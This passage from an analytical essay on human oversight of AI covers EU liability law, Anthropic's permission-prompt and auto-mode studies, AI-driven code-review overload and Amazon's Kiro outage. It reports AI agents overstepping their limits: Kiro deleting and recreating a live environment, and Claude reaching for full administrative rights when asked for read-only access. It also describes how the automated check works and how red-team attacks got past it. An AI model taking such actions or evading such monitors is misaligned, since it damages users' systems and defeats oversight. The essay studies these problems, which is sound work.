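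| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The course of the computation | Unclear roles, fatigue, accumulated bias, a system that adapts to its user in unintended ways |

The theory ignores human limits, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge. For a computer, asking someone 20 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order is equivalent to offering one choice among 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, but a person could manage only the 20 questions.

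A set-up can also appear to rely on human judgement more than it does. A system might prompt the overseer for an answer it could work out itself, or for a real judgement that then has no effect on the output. An auditor would miss this by counting the questions, but could detect it by rerunning cases with different human answers and checking whether the outputs change.

Failures often have several causes, and only some involve the person. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where the alarm system used no AI but relied on human checks. The alarm did not specify where the fire was. An employee on his third day sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Calling this human error would leave out the vague alarm, the lack of training and the rule that a person had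 to confirm a fire before anyone called for help.

Chiodo and colleagues think that European law focuses on ruling out trivial monitoring without specifying what should replace it. They would require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction. With involved interaction, a loan officer might decide whether a postcode should count, or what to use when an applicant has no credit history, instead of approving a finished score. But they offer no experiment showing that the officer would make better decisions this way, and she could introduce her own biases at each step.

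They also claim this creates an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. When someone approves or rejects one output, it is easy to establish what she did, but she may have little idea how the machine reached it. When she and the machine exchange many questions and answers, she sees more of the process and can influence it. But if harm results, a court may be unable to tell whose contribution caused it, because each answer affected the next question and each question may have affected how she thought.

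The problem is real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. If the machine always responds the same way to the same inputs, an investigator can replay the log with one of the officer's answers changed and see whether the loan would still have been refused. The replay won't show how she would have answered any new questions that followed, but it may be enough to show that one particular answer made the difference. A legislature can also make the company liable without requiring anyone to establish which part of the exchange caused the refusal.

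Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases on asbestos. Workers had developed a fatal cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so one that accounted for 30% would pay 30% of the damages. Decisions shared by people and AI have no obvious equivalent of hours of exposure. Parliament also reversed the rule for that cancer within months, letting a victim recover full damages from any one responsible employer, because proportional shares leave the victim short when one party can't pay. The same problem would arise with an individual overseer, who could seldom pay their share.

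### Who pays

The AI Act's fines for breaching these duties fall on companies and public bodies, not on the overseer they appoint. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The money does not go to the person harmed, who has to rely on other laws for compensation.

For physical injuries, the most important law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. These rules could have helped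 the Benavides family, who needed a forensic expert to obtain Tesla's data.

The directive also limits how far a manufacturer can reduce its liability by blaming a human overseer. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for the whole loss, although it may try to recover part of it from the other party. In the Benavides case, by contrast, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed. A European manufacturer could still owe less if the victim was careless, so a driver injured while supervising his car might receive less than an injured pedestrian.

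A wrong output is not necessarily a defect, though. Suppose that screening software and a radiologist both miss a woman's cancer. No such software finds every cancer, so a court would have to decide whether this software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the software met that standard, the woman would have to show that the hospital or the radiologist was at fault under national law.

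In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. A deployer's failure to monitor a system as instructed could have counted as such a fault. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant who blames a hospital for poor oversight therefore depends on national rules of proof.

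People who lose money or an opportunity have even fewer options. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused loan or a rejected job application. The GDPR allows compensation for breaches of its rules, including Article 22. A loan applicant could claim compensation if the lender's reviewer only repeated a score and the lender lacked the required safeguards. If the reviewer did consider her case but failed to notice that the score was wrong, she would have no claim under Article 22.

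## Coding agents: developers who approve what a model writes and does

The AI Act does not limit how many cases one overseer may handle, and a software developer who works with a coding agent can face hundreds of approval requests a day. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code, run commands on a computer and read the results, continuing until the task is finished. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

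Developers usually have two chances to stop a mistake, the first of which comes before the agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a cautious setting in which the agent asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. The developer sees the text of one command, such as an instruction to delete a folder, and has to work out what it will do. The text doesn't show whether the folder contains anything important.

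The second chance comes when the new code is ready to add to the shared codebase. The developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and a colleague usually reviews it before merging it. The reviewer sees which lines would change, a description and often the results of automated tests, but not normally the commands the agent ran. Unlike a bad command, which can do damage within seconds, bad code does none until someone merges and runs it.

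### Approving commands

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure leaves out the commands that never triggered a prompt. About half of active command-line users have written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

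New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to an earlier Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. That share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation, that users switch from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong, is plausible. But the increase in sessions without approvals may partly reflect distrustful users quitting long before their 750th session, and the figures don't show whether users interrupt the right steps.

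The 97% approval rate, like any override rate, can't show whether review works. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. A user who rejected 30 harmless commands and approved the dangerous one would approve 97%.

Anthropic measured the correction rate with a seeded test. It paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. Testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%). The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but testers who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts soonest.

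The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully.

Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with an automated check, which it calls auto mode. This became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The check allows safe actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

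On the same planted commands, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the check allowed. Using both would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, partly because the testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

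Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so its retention rate is unknown. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. As evidence that the check does "real work without slowing legitimate tasks", the company cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a blocked action. But the number of blocks can't establish that, for the same reason the number of approvals can't.

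Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would also change if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other. All this evidence comes from a company testing its own product, but the difference in the planted-command result is so large that moderate flaws in the study would not reverse it.

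Fewer interruptions also mean more code to review. By Anthropic's count, users at business customers that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests.

### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which remains anonymous, shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

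It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the mandate, and merged pull requests per engineer, the mandate's measure, rose by a factor of 2.31. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.46, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. Some of their other methods gave smaller effects.

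| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

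Percentages understate the change because there were about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. By rough arithmetic, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong or was just a quick click.

Careful review did not get faster. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received written comments took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the study, the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes on their own. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by having some work bypass human review.

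Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to revert more changes if reviewers had started approving many that visibly broke the product.

A flat revert rate doesn't show that review still catches as many defects. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, reviewers catch 20, and developers later notice and revert 10 of the other 30. If reviewers become less careful and catch only five, 45 defects get through. Developers can still end up reverting only 10 if they also notice a smaller share of the defects afterwards, which is likely when fewer people have read the code. Developers may also repair a defect with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and a security hole or a tangled design may go unnoticed for years.

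Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, so a smaller share of pull requests was reverted. Bug fixes rose even more, by 2.6 times. He and his colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Developers who submitted AI-written changes submitted more fixes soon afterwards, but they also submitted more new features, which suggests that they were busier in general.

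The merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This result is harder to interpret because a high merge rate could mean good code or lenient reviewers, and when the reviewing changes, the rate no longer measures the same thing.

This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in projects run by AI developers and other large organisations, changes with traces of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Reviewers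 also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those without signs of AI, so the increase in AI-written code may be leaving them less attention for the rest.

### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an agent acting with an engineer's permissions was involved in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The company and the Financial Times disagree about the cause.

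According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such a change would normally require.

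Amazon blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It says the event was extremely limited, affecting one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It told the press that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

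In both accounts, an AI tool was involved and the engineer's access was too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the system, but a person might not have done so. The agent's choice of action can therefore be a cause of the outage, along with the permissions that allowed it. It is also unclear from Amazon's statements whether the engineer approved the deletion at a prompt or had let Kiro act without asking. If the engineer approved it, the prompt failed in the same way as most of those in Anthropic's experiment.

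The user in "user error" was an Amazon engineer working with an Amazon tool under Amazon's access rules, so Amazon was the provider, the deployer and the employer. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, as GeekWire points out, so it has a commercial reason to say that the tool was not at fault. If a customer's agent deleted a system in the same way, calling it user error would leave the customer with the loss.

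Amazon corrected one engineer's access and also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If a second reviewer could have prevented an outage, the working rules are partly at fault, no matter who typed the instruction.

The newspaper also reported a second AWS outage involving an AI tool. Amazon calls that claim false and told GeekWire that the incident happened elsewhere in the company.

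Another dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the phrase before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI at all. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. An approval prompt could not have helped, because the tool only advised and the engineer made the change.

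Reports of new approval rules also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change. That rule would be compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to everyone, whether or not they used AI.

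### Who answers for code that nobody wrote

At Amazon, it was at least clear which engineer had set the agent to work. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent writes a change, an AI tool reviews it and a person approves it without comment. The developer who submitted the change may have done little more than describe the task. The reviewer may assume that the developer understood the code, while the developer may be relying on the reviewer to check it.

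Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses "unowned judgment" for this kind of gap, in which AI has shaped a decision but no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. Ye's examples come from academic peer review and journalism. Asking whether a reviewer used AI would not show whether she owns a criticism. If she used a model to polish her own criticism of a paper, she still owns it. But if she submits an objection that the model produced and that she can't defend, she is formally responsible for a judgment she never made.

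A label recording the share of AI-written code doesn't show whether the developer understands the program. One developer may let an agent write every line and still be able to explain why the program stores passwords the way it does. Another may write half of it by hand and accept the agent's design without understanding it. The second developer is the greater risk, though the label would make the first look riskier.

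Labels can also be wrong. The company that He and colleagues studied marks AI-written pull requests and separately logs who uses its main AI tools. Of 113 developers with no recorded use of those tools, 36 had submitted at least one pull request marked as AI-written.

Ye proposes "ownership checkpoints" for the most important decisions, where a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, answer challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. A company might require this for software changes that affect payments, access controls or the deletion of customer data, and set less strict requirements for routine changes.

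Ye also argues that people will hide their use of AI if they get less credit for work when they admit it. This would be a problem for a rule like the one Amazon denies having, under which only AI-assisted changes need a senior engineer's approval. A junior engineer could avoid the delay by not mentioning the agent. If the rule depended on how risky the change is instead, she would have no such reason to hide the agent.

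The proposal comes from a short position paper that doesn't test it, and a checkpoint could easily become a formality, as when doctors signed insurance denials without opening the file. To prevent this, a company could pick a few approved changes at random each month and ask the responsible person to explain them. She would also need time to understand the code. If each reviewer has twice as many changes to handle, making her answerable for all of them without reducing the load would mean blaming her for mistakes she didn't have time to catch.

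### Remedies on trial

One remedy is to ask for fewer approvals, at points where the answer matters more. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so it is easier to judge than a single command. The higher rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones, since many may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. A test with errors planted in plans would settle this. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that every later command will be safe.

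He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. They also suggest targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly. But reviewers could easily meet a target for written comments by writing trivial ones, and the company's experience with its output target shows how much a single number can leave out.

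Automated checks can take over part of the work. They don't get tired, and Anthropic's check performed equally well early and late in a session. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the check. After improvements, it missed 7% of simulated attacks, down from 12%. Those attacks were designed to defeat the check, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

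Much less is known about AI tools that review code before it is merged. He et al. note that researchers have only begun to evaluate these tools, although at the company He et al. studied, they now review more changes than people do. Similar models may miss the same errors, which would make a second automated review less useful.

Limits on what an agent can reach don't require anyone to notice a mistake. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check caught the mismatch, but it would not have been needed if the agent's own account had lacked the power to grant that role. Likewise, in the AWS outage, an agent that could not delete the system could not have caused the interruption that way, whatever the engineer approved. However, a tightly restricted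 agent can do less, so developers under pressure to produce more have a reason to ask for wider access.

Planted defects could show whether any of this works at the merge stage, as the planted commands did for prompts. The company would have to set its systems to block the merge in case nobody catches the defect. It could also compare results from busy and quiet weeks to find out how many changes a person can review before the correction rate drops, and set the workload accordingly.
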